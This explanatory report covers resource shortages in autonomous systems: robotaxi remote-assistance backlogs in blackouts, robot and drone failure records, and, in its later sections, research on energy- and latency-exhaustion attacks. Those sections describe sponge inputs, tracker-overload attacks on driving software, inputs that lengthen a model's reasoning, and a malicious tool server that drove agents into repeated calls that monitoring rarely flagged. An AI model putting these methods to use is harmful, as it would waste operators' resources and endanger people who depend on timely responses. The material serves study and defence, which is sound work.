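A company with plenty of staff for an ordinary day can still keep its cars waiting for most of an hour. Suppose 20 remote assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total, and the fleet normally sends 10 a minute. Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and 100 requests arrive every minute for half an hour.

The backlog grows by 60 requests a minute until it reaches 1,800. At 40 a minute, the assistants need another 45 minutes to clear it, so the last car in the queue waits 45 minutes. A car that sends its request *t* minutes into the surge waits 60*t* ÷ 40, or 1.5*t*, minutes. After 80 seconds, new requests face a wait of two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage event in California.

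This doesn't show in the daily average. Over 24 hours, the fleet sends 17,100 requests, or about 12 a minute, which is less than a third of what the assistants can handle. A manager looking at that figure might well conclude that the company has too many assistants.

Staffing for the average, with some margin, works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a parked lorry or roadworks. If requests arrive at random at an average of 10 a minute, the chance of more than 40 in any minute is less than one in a trillion. Demand also becomes steadier, relative to its size, as the fleet grows. But a blackout affects every car in the area at once, so the surge in requests grows in proportion to the fleet. A company that bases its expansion on ordinary days can therefore become more vulnerable to blackouts even as it gets more efficient.

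The table shows how three changes would affect the example.

| Change | Largest backlog | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 45 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| No new requests after the first 5 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| Cars send 60% fewer requests | 0 | No queue |

Hiring 20 more people for a rare half-hour is expensive and still leaves a queue. Waymo's new alert resembles the change in the third row because it lets managers act earlier, and its blackout notice resembles the change in the last row. Sending fewer requests is probably the cheapest remedy, but cars would then cross dark junctions without a human check on the kind of evening Waymo introduced the check for.

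A real queue would behave somewhat differently. A waiting car normally sends no further requests, so the backlog cannot be much larger than the number of cars. But a car that waits in a junction blocks others, which may then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars. He suspects the industry is poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays much worse than the shortage of staff alone would. If one car is holding up five others, an assistant should deal with it first, even if its request came last.

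Other kinds of help can run short in the same event. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. A backup hotline is of limited use if the people who answer it are already busy with the first problem. In Wuhan, the police had to help passengers who could not reach Apollo Go.

### What companies disclosed about remote assistants

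Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it has approximately 70 remote assistants, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* reports that Waymo employs this number. If 70 is the whole staff rather than the number on duty, only about 17 people would be at work at any moment, because keeping one desk occupied day and night takes about four full-time employees. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

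Markey's office asked six other companies the same questions: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox. All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how close a company is to a backlog on an ordinary day, let alone during a blackout. A further question is how many vehicles one person can supervise well.

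The companies were more willing to discuss connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 for its American assistants and 250 for those abroad, a difference that Markey's office treats as a safety risk. The difference could be a risk when a person steers a car remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 miles per hour, but Waymo's assistants only give advice. A two-minute stoppage is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay, so moving every assistant to the United States would barely have shortened the queue in December.

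Remote assistants need to answer correctly as well as quickly. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Such mistakes could become more common if a company presses its assistants to hurry during a surge.

Markey's office found no federal standards for any of this work. After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, called for rules on remote operation. The most useful rule might require companies to show how long cars would wait for help if most of a city's fleet needed it within the same few minutes.

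### Is stopping in the road a safe fallback?

The case for stopping is based on what a single car should do when its software cannot establish that a junction is safe to cross. Driving on might kill someone, while waiting usually means a delay of a few minutes. Industry insiders cited by HK01 made a similar argument after the Wuhan failure. They said the cars had probably run a safety check and stopped deliberately, and that this is a normal way to protect people. In San Francisco, nearly all the long stops ended without anyone having to fetch the car.

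But stopping doesn't always protect even the car's own passengers, because drivers on a fast road may not expect a stationary car. Wang's report from Wuhan mentions videos of other vehicles that had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, and passengers like Lu were afraid to get out.

The argument is much weaker when many cars stop together. Suppose four parallel streets connect two parts of a city, and a stalled robotaxi blocks each of them 5% of the time (again, the numbers are invented). If the cars stall for unrelated reasons, all four streets are blocked at once only 1/160,000 of the time, so an ambulance can nearly always get through. But if one event stalls cars on every street, the ambulance has no way through. A safety test that examines one car at a time would not show whether cars are likely to stall together.

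Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. For four years he has been trying to add a minimum standard to the term's definition in SAE J3016, the industry's document on levels of driving automation. He thinks a car that waits for remote help in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3, where the system still depends on a person, rather than level 4, where it can reach safety alone.

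Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should have pulled over instead, and several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull off the road when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. To do this, a car must find a space without help, which may be impossible on a crowded street or a bridge. It must also pull over early, because once cars have filled a junction, none of them may have room to reach the kerb.

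A company can also reduce the number of cars at risk by sending them to park as soon as a large disruption begins. Waymo sent its cars to park only after almost an hour of unusually high demand. Recalling a whole fleet puts many cars on the road at once, so it may be better to park them nearby first and bring them back in stages, as Waymo says it did.

At a dark traffic light, the car can follow the four-way-stop rule without requesting confirmation. Waymo has chosen this for marked blackouts, and the thousands of crossings on 20 December are some evidence that its cars can manage it. Those crossings are weaker evidence about the junctions where the software did request confirmation, because those junctions were presumably more difficult.

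China may soon require cars to respond reasonably using their own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The July commentary on Apollo Go describes a draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June 2026, that contains this rule. A company could test its cars by disconnecting one in a busy lane, on an elevated road and in the middle of a junction, then simulating the same disconnections with a hundred cars.

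## Failure records of field robots and drones

When a robot stalls in a corridor or a drone falls into a field, the failure usually gets one line in a log at most. A few hundred such entries can show how often machines fail and which faults are common, though a single entry explains very little. Many of these records include mean time between failures, which is the operating time divided by the number of failures, and availability, which is the share of time a machine is fit for use.

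The records contain no single figure for how often machines run out of time, memory, energy or connectivity. In most of them, failures are grouped by the part that stopped working, so a failure caused by a broken radio can be in the same category as one caused by driving out of radio range.

### Ground robots in the early 2000s

The best-known failure counts cover military and urban search-and-rescue robots. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The mean time between failures was 8 hours, and availability was below 50%. The platform caused 42% of the field robots' failures, and the control system caused 29%.

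A year later, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the record to 15 robots and three years. The mean time between failures had risen to 24 hours and availability to 54%. The control system was now the most common source of failures, at 32%. If availability is defined in the usual way, as working time divided by total time, each failure put a robot out of service for about 20 hours on average.

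If failures came at random, a robot with a mean of 24 hours between failures would have a 72% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift, and one with a mean of 8 hours would have a 37% chance. However, Carlson and colleagues warn that the times between failures of real robots varied so widely that averages of past times do not reliably predict future ones.

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, compared ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). One covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, one was their own two-year record, and eight were field tests by an army evaluation office. Robots in these studies typically ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. The main cause of failure varied by study. Effectors, the moving parts a robot uses to act on its surroundings, caused 50% of failures in one, while the control system caused 54% in another.

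These percentages don't show how often the computers were overloaded, because control systems can also fail for other reasons. Connectivity was a problem, since Carlson and Murphy list limited wireless range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes of failure. They don't list flat batteries, perhaps because crews could change them between runs.

Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that the range of 6 to 20 hours also depends on what counts as a failure. In two of her sources, people could repair about two-thirds of the failures on the spot. In another, 94% of failures stopped the task until somebody repaired the robot. These figures are more than twenty years old and reflect the radios and computers of their time.

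### Newer records of robots at work

Indoor robots that work for weeks at a time seem to have more trouble with computers and networks than with wheels. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes service robots in everyday buildings. In its 2015 deployments, most failures came from computer-related problems such as USB drivers, power cables and network faults. Because that category includes power cables, a count of energy problems based on category names alone would miss some.

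TritonBot, a receptionist and tour guide at the University of California San Diego, had to manage time, memory, energy and connectivity. *Robotic Reliability Engineering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the robot's batteries lasted about six hours and that it sometimes lost its connection in Wi-Fi blind spots, though reconnecting fixed this. Almost everything ran on one computer, where demanding programs could use up the processor or the memory. When that computer had network trouble, the developers could not connect to it to find out why.

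The developers cut processor use by 45% by running only the programs that TritonBot needed at the time. It doesn't need face recognition while it is moving, for example. Stopping and restarting programs also reduced the effect of memory leaks, in which a program gradually takes more memory than it needs. The developers also moved part of the face recognition to a more powerful computer elsewhere, which saved processor time but made the robot more dependent on its network.

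The most detailed recent count, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), covers a single day on which 96 robots practised tasks such as packaging phones, with operators nearby to reset the equipment. During 660 robot-hours, the researchers recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. Computing or network faults started 19 of them, hardware faults (including battery faults) started nine, and in two cases a robot wasn't ready.

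Four robots stopped within two minutes of each other because a host computer ran out of memory, and they did not return to service that day. Their consecutive numbers suggest that they shared a computer. But faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time, because the software restarted failed parts without stopping the other robots. The researchers estimated that if every fault had stopped all 96 robots for ten minutes, the fleet would have completed about a quarter fewer task attempts.

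This is good evidence that computing and network faults can outnumber broken parts even when engineers are in the room. It is weaker evidence about outdoor machines, because the model controlling these robots ran in a data centre and was connected to them by a dedicated 30-gigabit link, which no pavement robot has, and because one day is too short for most parts to wear out.

A much longer record comes from Sentry, an underwater research vehicle. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports on 445 dives with about 5,400 hours of operation. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives, but the crew aborted only 24. The failure rate is therefore about one per 28 hours if every dive that departed from the plan counts as a failure, or one per 225 hours if only aborted dives count.

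Two language models sorted the events into categories. They agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the rest by hand. No single cause accounted for a majority. The categories are hardware, software, environment and human error, and each can include failures caused by a shortage. A power failure counts as hardware, memory overflow as software, and running out of time because of outside planning as human error. Counting the shortages would require going back to the written accounts of the dives.

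These rates measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that reliability has stayed the same for twenty years. The search-and-rescue robots averaged 24 hours between failures, the 96 robots had one incident per 22 robot-hours, and Sentry had one troubled dive per 28 hours. But the 96-robot count includes interruptions that lasted minutes, while the older robots were out of action for most of a day. Sentry's figure counts each troubled dive once, however many things went wrong on it.

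### What drone accident records count

The most useful peer-reviewed count of drone accidents and incidents is ten years old. Wild, Murray and Baxter examined events from around the world in *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (2016). According to General Aviation News' *Most drone accidents cause by technology failures* (2016), the sample contained 152 reports from 2006 to 2015, and the most common cause was loss of communication. *Tech issues cause most drone accidents, study finds* (2016) reports that technical problems of all kinds caused 64% of the events. Wild and colleagues stressed the contrast with airliners, where human factors are still the main contributor.

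A cause's share of accidents can change even when the technology and the rate of accidents from that cause do not. Suppose 100 accidents include 60 pilot errors and 20 lost links. If better training halves the pilot errors, 70 accidents remain and the share due to lost links rises from 20% to 29%, although drones lose contact as often as before.

Drones made up a quarter of the reports that Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) received in 2021, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drones "now account for a quarter of all UK aviation accident reports"*. The largest category was loss of control in flight, which usually meant that the aircraft had stopped responding or begun to move erratically. These terms describe what the pilot saw, and any of several faults could be the cause.

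The short case reports show that the cause of a failure can be very different from what the symptoms suggest. Near Tilbury in July 2024, a pilot lost communication with a survey drone, which came down in a field. The battery had come loose, although the symptoms suggested a radio failure (AAIB, 2024). Near Puttenham in April 2026, a model aircraft stopped responding and hit a car. Its battery still had about half its charge, so the aircraft had not run out of energy, but nobody established the cause.

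A drone can also lose power while its battery is still charged. A drone filming a fire in Shetland fell inside the emergency services' cordon, probably because its battery had moved in its holder, according to AAIB (2021). Investigators quoted by DroneXL (2023) thought a police drone's battery had probably disconnected in flight, and the pilot had no warning before the motors stopped. On a larger drone, the Phoenix Wings Orca, a software bug and a second pilot's controller still set to "disarm" cut power to the motors at a height of 60 metres, according to AAIB (2025). A bigger battery would not have prevented any of these failures, but a database with a single "power" category would group all three with flat batteries.

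The published numbers are too small to estimate reliably what share of accidents each cause accounts for. The AAIB (2026) review for April and May 2026 lists six events. One was a confirmed loss of radio link, none was a flat battery, and two had no known cause. Even if those six were a random sample of all drone accidents, one link loss in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

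### What a drone does when contact or charge runs low

Manufacturers' rules differ, and operators can often choose the response before take-off. On losing its link, a typical small drone goes through these steps:

1. It waits a few seconds in case the interruption is brief.
2. It holds its position. An aircraft with wings has to circle instead.
3. If contact does not return, it climbs to a height that the operator set beforehand, high enough to clear nearby obstacles.
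4. It flies to the place where it took off, usually in a straight line.
5. It lands there, unless the operator has regained contact and taken over.

The low-battery rule usually has two thresholds. At the higher one, the drone warns the operator and starts flying home, though the operator can normally cancel the return. At the lower one, the drone lands wherever it is, because it has little more charge than it needs to descend.

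Holding position worked well for a Tekever AR5, a large surveillance drone, near Lydd in February 2025. Its ground station lost electrical power, which cut the link. The AAIB traced the power loss to a laptop whose disconnection had isolated the backup supply. The drone had plenty of energy and circled until the crew had set up emergency communications and could fly it home. Its transponder was working, so air traffic controllers could see it throughout.

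A drone's automatic return can fail even over a short distance. In March 2021, a pilot launched a drone with its battery at 35% in a disused quarry in Dudley. After about four minutes, it began an automatic return but failed to climb to its set height of 80 metres and collided (AAIB, 2021).

Letting the operator cancel an automatic return also has drawbacks and benefits. In December 2025, a drone searching for a missing person at night near Willington, in County Durham, started to return because its battery was low. The pilot cancelled the return and flew on manually, and the drone hit a power line the pilot had not seen (AAIB, 2026). The drone might have hit the same line on its automatic route, so the cancellation may not have caused the crash. A pilot searching for a missing person also has good reason to keep flying a little longer.

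### When the two rules conflict

The lost-link rule works only if the drone has enough charge to wait and then fly home. Suppose a drone has 30 Wh left and draws 200 W while waiting. It needs 17 Wh to fly home and 5 Wh to land, which leaves 8 Wh, enough to wait for 2.4 minutes. If the rule set a fixed waiting time of five minutes, the drone would not have enough charge left to fly home.

If a headwind doubles the energy needed for the flight home, to 34 Wh, as the turn-back calculation allows for, the drone cannot get back even if it leaves at once. The lost-link rule still sends it towards home. When the battery runs low on the way, the low-battery rule takes over and lands the drone on whatever is below, which may be a lake or a main road. If the link had been working, the operator could have steered it to a field.

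If the drone detects a building across its path but cannot plan a detour, it may also hover in front of it until the battery forces it down. In other cases, the sensors may miss the obstacle. A DJI Mini 5 hit a high-voltage line in south London in May 2026 while its pilot was relying on automatic obstacle avoidance, which the AAIB notes is not designed to detect power lines. A greater return height avoids more obstacles, but the climb uses charge and the wind is often stronger higher up.

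If a drone loses contact and then runs low on battery while returning home, the emergency landing has to take priority over the return, because the drone will come down anyway once the battery is empty, and a controlled descent is usually better than a fall. It is better to resolve this conflict earlier, when contact fails. The drone can then check whether it can still reach home and, if it can't, head for a closer landing place that the operator chose before take-off.

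### An outage that stopped two dozen boats

A whole fleet can lose its link at once, as San Francisco's stalled robotaxis did on a smaller scale. In the best-documented recent case at sea, a worldwide failure of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network cut off millions of users in August 2025. It left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off the Californian coast during a test and stopped operations for almost an hour. This account comes from *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

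The Navy had a different problem with Starlink earlier, in April 2025, when the connection was unreliable during tests with several uncrewed boats and flying drones because controlling so many vehicles used so much data. A Navy safety report said that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also cited problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In other tests in the weeks before the August outage, connections dropped intermittently for unclear reasons.

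These shortages need different remedies. In April, the boats could in principle have sent less video, or the Navy could have operated fewer boats at once. Neither would have helped in August, when there was no connection to share. A second network would have helped then, as long as it did not depend on the first and the boats could switch to it without a command from shore.

Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink's ubiquity is worth the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for a boat that can drift safely or continue its task alone, but harder to defend for one that needs constant instructions in a busy shipping lane. Neither the Navy nor SpaceX responded to Reuters, and outsiders cannot tell how often such disruptions occur without knowing the total hours of testing.

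### What the records leave out

Most records omit operating hours, and even people who have them may count them differently. *Results of the Survey* (2017), which asked robotics developers about failures, found that actual failure rates were rarely available. Some respondents gave high figures for the time between failures because they had included idle time, despite instructions not to. A robot that works two hours a day and fails every fifth day has a mean of 10 working hours between failures, or 120 hours if idle time is included. The developers of the STRANDS robots also reported how much of the time their robots were active, since an idle robot can easily run for weeks.

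Accident databases also miss most of the occasions when a fallback state worked. If a thousand drones lose contact and 995 return home safely, the database may record only the other five. Readers then cannot tell whether drones rarely lose contact or often lose it and usually return safely.

Reporting rules also affect the totals. The *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026) from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, counts both mandatory and voluntary reports, so an operator who reports every small problem will look worse than one who reports only crashes. In January 2025, Denmark began using a new system that includes mandatory reports of drone accidents and serious incidents. It now publishes monthly figures by type of event, according to AIB's *UAS statistics*. A rise in either country's figures might reflect more accidents, more flights or more diligent reporting.

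Accident records often rely on the account of someone who may have caused the accident. Across all kinds of aviation, the AAIB opened 131 "record-only" investigations in 2025, compared with 24 formal or field investigations. Record-only cases depend largely on what the aircraft's commander reported, and the AAIB says it cannot assure their accuracy. A pilot may honestly describe a flat battery as a sudden loss of power. An investigator could reasonably blame either the pilot for taking off with too little charge or the software for allowing it. The Willington crash could accurately be recorded as a low battery, a cancelled return or a collision with a power line.

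Better records would need to cover events before any crash. For robots in care homes, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed docking attempts, network drops and recovery times. A similar log for drones could record the battery charge, link status and flying time whenever an automatic return begins, even if the drone then lands normally.

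## Experiments with inputs designed to exhaust a machine

Failure records rarely show whether anyone intended a shortage, but an attacker can cause one by giving a machine work that requires far more resources than it appears to. Computer security traditionally aims to keep information secret, keep it correct, and keep systems available to the people who need them. An attack on availability can do harm even if every answer is correct, because the answers may arrive too late, or producing them may drain the battery or cost the owner too much money.

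Designers usually plan for typical inputs, but the worst input can require many times more resources. A crowded street may happen to bring a robot's perception system close to its worst case, and an attacker searches for that case deliberately.

### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) named these inputs for the way they soak up energy and time. They work because two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. A translation program, for instance, divides text into tokens and writes the translation one token at a time. An unusual string may become many more tokens than ordinary text of the same length and produce a much longer translation. Some chips also save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and certain inputs use more energy because they leave fewer zeros to skip.

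The researchers measured the effect on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, and estimated it for a simulated custom chip. For one English-to-German translator, energy use on the graphics card rose 31-fold, from 28 to 875 joules, and the delay grew 26-fold. The effect was much smaller on short tasks. When a model only had to judge whether a brief sentence was grammatical, its energy use rose by 11% and its running time did not rise. The effect on image recognition was also weaker, which fits the fact that many image networks do the same arithmetic on every input of a given size.

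The largest increases in energy use and delay came from searches that used the internal details of the target model. When the researchers tried ready-made inputs on other translation systems, both rose by factors of only about 1.6 to 3.3.

The researchers also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service without access to its internal workings. By timing its replies, they found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds to translate, compared with 1 millisecond for ordinary text. This 6,000-fold slowdown is the maximum, and it is so large partly because the normal time was so short. The experiments used about 200,000 queries. The researchers ran the attack at night, when servers are easier to cool and energy costs less, and reported the problem to Microsoft. They showed that a single request to a commercial service could be very slow, but they did not try to make the service fail for other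 customers.

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed limiting the energy or time a model may spend on one input, and planning hardware around the worst case instead of the average. Designers of real-time systems already treat processor time this way. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes later attacks that raise a model's energy use by tampering with its training data or stored weights instead of its inputs.

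### From extra objects to simulated collisions

A driverless car's camera software often works in two stages. A detector marks the objects in each image, and a tracker matches them with objects from earlier images to work out how they are moving. The tracker keeps an object in memory for a while after it disappears from view, since a pedestrian may only have walked behind a van.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploited the tracker's memory of earlier images. Previous attacks filled images with false objects, but detectors usually cap the number of objects per image, which limited the damage. The tracker's list can exceed that cap because it holds objects from many images. As an invented example, suppose the cap is 100 objects and the tracker remembers each one for 30 images. The list can then grow to 3,000 objects, and the software may have to make 300,000 comparisons for each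 new image, instead of about 400 with 20 real objects in view.

The attack changed the images so slightly that a person would hardly notice. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, it raised the delay of one common combination of detector and tracker to 1,082 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 15 metres. The reported increase implies a normal delay of about 21 milliseconds. The stronger of two earlier attacks raised the delay to 411 milliseconds.

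To test whether such delays cause crashes, Ma and colleagues ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and inserted delays based on their measurements. In one scene another car changed lanes, and in the other the cars met at a junction with a stop sign. They ran each scene ten times with each of four perception systems. With the new attack, 76 of the 80 runs (95%) ended in a crash according to the paper's detailed results, although its introduction gives 70%. The earlier attacks caused crashes in about 30% of runs, and there were no crashes without an attack.

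The evidence that these attacks cause delays is stronger than the evidence that the delays cause collisions. In one system, an earlier attack caused a delay of about 2.5 seconds and crashes in 40% to 50% of runs. In another, the new attack caused a delay of only 0.6 seconds but crashes in 80% to 90% of runs, so the measured delays alone don't explain the crash rates.

The attack also required full knowledge of the detector, and Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work on a real road. *SlowPerception* (2024) came closer to road conditions by using a projector to add patterns to real scenes. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds, and the tracker handled an average of 1,918 objects. The researchers filmed the scenes with a camera that imitated a car's view, so they tested perception software but not braking. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026)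 studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer, and reports that arbitrary text does not reliably have this effect.

### Longer reasoning and repeated tool calls

Many newer language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer usually pays for those tokens too. *OverThink* (2025) examines inputs that lengthen this reasoning, and notes that reasoning models can use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task. It also compares the price of a million output tokens for GPT-3.5 in 2023, which was $1.50, with $270 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Comparing a basic model with a premium one probably exaggerates the general trend, but wasted tokens can clearly be expensive.

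A cap on response length limits the damage from one long answer, but an agent can produce many responses during one task and so use far more resources. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested what happens when an attacker controls a tool server, the program that supplies an agent with a tool. The altered server led the agent to call the same tool repeatedly, with long requests, before it finally returned the correct result.

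Across six models and 464 queries, the attack raised average output to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query. The increases ranged from 66-fold to 658-fold, with the largest in a model that normally needed only 87 tokens. Energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold. The text in progress took up 35% to 74% of the graphics memory set aside for it, compared with less than 1% in most normal runs. Other users' work on the same machines slowed to about half speed.

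Most tasks still succeeded. Depending on the model and the test set, 76% to 96% of queries produced both the excessive calls and a correct answer, while the same models answered 84% to 100% correctly without an attack. Monitoring software flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, because the repeated calls looked like a required part of the procedure. Limits on tokens and calls reduced resource use, but the attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible.

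Zhou and colleagues ran these experiments in a simulator with one tool per task, and the attack required the agent to be using the attacker's server already. Results could differ for agents that combine many tools over a long task.

An attacker may not need repeated tool calls to run up an agent's bill. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies costs that recur because an agent keeps old tool results in its context window and sends them to the model again at every step. A 30,000-token result that stays in the window for 20 further steps adds 600,000 billed input tokens. *Sponge Tool Attack* (2026), which calls this kind of harm "denial of efficiency", assumes that the agent already has a limit on tool calls.

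### A budget the agent cannot change

*Bounded Autonomy* describes a defence with several layers. The outermost layer is the set of limits on calls and time given earlier, plus a maximum of 100 steps per run. Within these limits, ordinary software that the agent cannot alter controls the spending:

1. It divides the task into fixed subtasks before the run starts. The agent can choose how to do each one but cannot add more to obtain a larger budget.
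2. It gives each subtask a single token allowance, based on runs of similar tasks without an attack. The calculation starts from an amount that covered the demand in 95% of those tasks, then adds a correction for underestimates and a 2% margin. Trying again does not renew the allowance.
3. Before each model call, it sets aside the most that the call could use. Afterwards it charges the actual amount and returns the rest.
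4. When the agent finishes a subtask, it checks the result in the business's own records instead of trusting the agent's report.

Setting tokens aside in advance guarantees that the total stays under the cap, provided the software counts tokens correctly. It also blocks some calls that would have stayed under it. Suppose a subtask has 40,000 tokens left and the next call has 30,000 tokens of input. If the longest permitted answer is 16,000 tokens, the software refuses the call, even if the actual answer would have used only 500.

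Recovery can begin when a subtask uses up its allowance, gets stuck in a loop or meets a temporary fault. The software first checks whether the interrupted action took place so that, for example, a customer doesn't receive two refunds. It then restarts the subtask from verified facts and leaves out suspicious text. All recoveries in a run share the token reserve and the three attempts mentioned earlier, and nothing can refill either.

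The researchers tested the defence with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. The undefended agent had the same subtasks but no budgets, independent checks or recovery. One attack added long, useless text to the conversation up to four times. A second put up to 512 kilobytes of repetitive text into a single tool result. The third replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors.

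The table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen, which used about 179,000 tokens per task on average without an attack.

| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the conversation | 275,000 | 213,000 | 14 points lower |
| Oversized tool result | 913,000 | 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False timeout errors | 218,000 | 207,000 | 5 points higher |

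The defence similarly cut DeepSeek's token use, from about 720,000 to 186,000 under the largest tool result. But under the strongest version of every attack, DeepSeek completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it.

The defence did little harm to ordinary work overall. When there was no attack, Qwen completed 76% of tasks both with and without the defence, and used 0.2% more tokens with it. With the defence, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 83% to 86% and its token use fell by 1.4%. Results varied more between individual industries. In telephone service, the defence raised token use by 9% for Qwen and 5% for DeepSeek. Success rates changed by five points in several groups, but that is only one task in a group of 20. The token totals leave out the tokens spent preparing the budgets, which required separate practice runs for each model and industry.

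The recovery reserve was essential. With recovery on, Qwen completed 55% to 64% of the attacked tasks, depending on the attack. When the researchers switched it off, Qwen completed only 21% to 31%. An undefended agent still completed 57% under the strongest version of the first attack, so a strict budget without recovery would have prevented the agent from finishing many tasks that the attack alone would only have made more expensive.

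The comparison did not include an agent with one plain token cap, so it doesn't show how much the more elaborate design adds. Cutting oversized tool results short might alone have produced much of the largest saving. The attacks were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker could study the budgets and adapt. The defence also needs records that software can check to confirm that a subtask is complete, which exist for a refund but are harder to find for a research report.

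### Choosing a cap

A tight token cap stops waste, but it can also cut off difficult, legitimate requests. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) found that reasoning models use more tokens on harder questions, so a high token count is weak evidence of an attack.

In another invented example, an agent receives 1,000 honest tasks, of which 950 need 100,000 tokens each and 50 need 400,000. Ten more tasks look ordinary, but attackers have made them use 900,000 tokens each. A fixed cap of 200,000 tokens per task saves 7 million tokens on the attacked tasks, but it also stops all 50 difficult tasks halfway, after they have used 10 million tokens in total. A cap of 500,000 lets every honest task finish and still saves 4 million tokens on the attacked tasks.

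Setting the cap by task can work better. If ordinary tasks get 150,000 tokens and difficult ones get 500,000, every legitimate task finishes and the saving rises to 7.5 million tokens. But somebody has to estimate the difficulty in advance. Agents can misjudge their own needs, and an attacker may disguise a simple task as a difficult one. Records of similar past tasks are probably a safer basis for the estimate, as in *Bounded Autonomy*, though they help little with a new kind of work.

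A third possibility is degraded service, in which an agent near its limit could switch to a cheaper model, skip optional checks, report its partial results or ask a person whether to continue. This suits legitimate tasks that are almost finished. But if an attack pushes hundreds of tasks to their limits together, there will be too few people to answer the agents' questions, much as there were too few Waymo remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout. None of these experiments measured how well degraded service works under attack.

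The choice matters most for safety functions. If a car's software shuts down the tracker when it exceeds its time limit, the car loses track of the traffic around it, so enforcing the limit causes the denial of service the attacker wanted. Stopping the car is safer, but then anyone with a suitable projector might be able to block a junction.

The tracker could instead discard some objects to stay on time, though a flood of false objects might then push out a real pedestrian. To avoid this, it would need to favour objects near the car's path, or those that radar or a laser scanner has confirmed. Ma and colleagues varied several existing settings, including the maximum number of detections, and concluded that adjusting them could not fully prevent the attack and usually made normal performance much worse. A time budget for perception still helps protect braking and steering from the overload,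 as long as the car has a safe response when perception is late.

### How common are these attacks?

The experiments don't show how often people deliberately exhaust machines outside a laboratory. *Persistent Billable State* cites a 2026 catalogue by Sajjad Khan of 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets. Programming errors and poor estimates can cause overruns as easily as attacks can, and a list of incidents doesn't establish a rate. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language models. The listing shows that specialists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

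Such attacks may be rare for several reasons. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that finding a sponge example by querying an unfamiliar model can take prohibitively long, partly because the target slows down as the search succeeds. Shumailov and colleagues also assumed that the target did not limit the number of requests, but many commercial services do. An attacker may also gain nothing if the only effect is to raise someone else's bill.

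Victims may not recognise an attack when the answers are correct and the only symptom is a larger bill. A malicious tool server can also affect every agent that uses it, so its owner would not have to find each victim separately. Companies that run agents could look for such attacks by comparing the tokens used per task across tool servers. If similar tasks use 50 times as many tokens with one server as with another, the company has a reason to investigate, though the cause may be a bug.

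## Experiments on agents that run out of memory

A long tool result adds to an agent's bill at every later step and takes up room in the context window that the agent needs for the rest of its work. A developer can choose a model with a larger window or remove text from the existing one. A larger window needs a lot of data-centre memory. Removing text takes few resources, but the text may include an instruction that the agent is still supposed to follow.

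### What each token costs to store

A language model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Processing them again every time would be slow, so the software stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the token gets later, and the value holds the information the model uses. The model has many layers, each with its own keys and values, and each layer has several heads, which weigh the earlier tokens in different ways.

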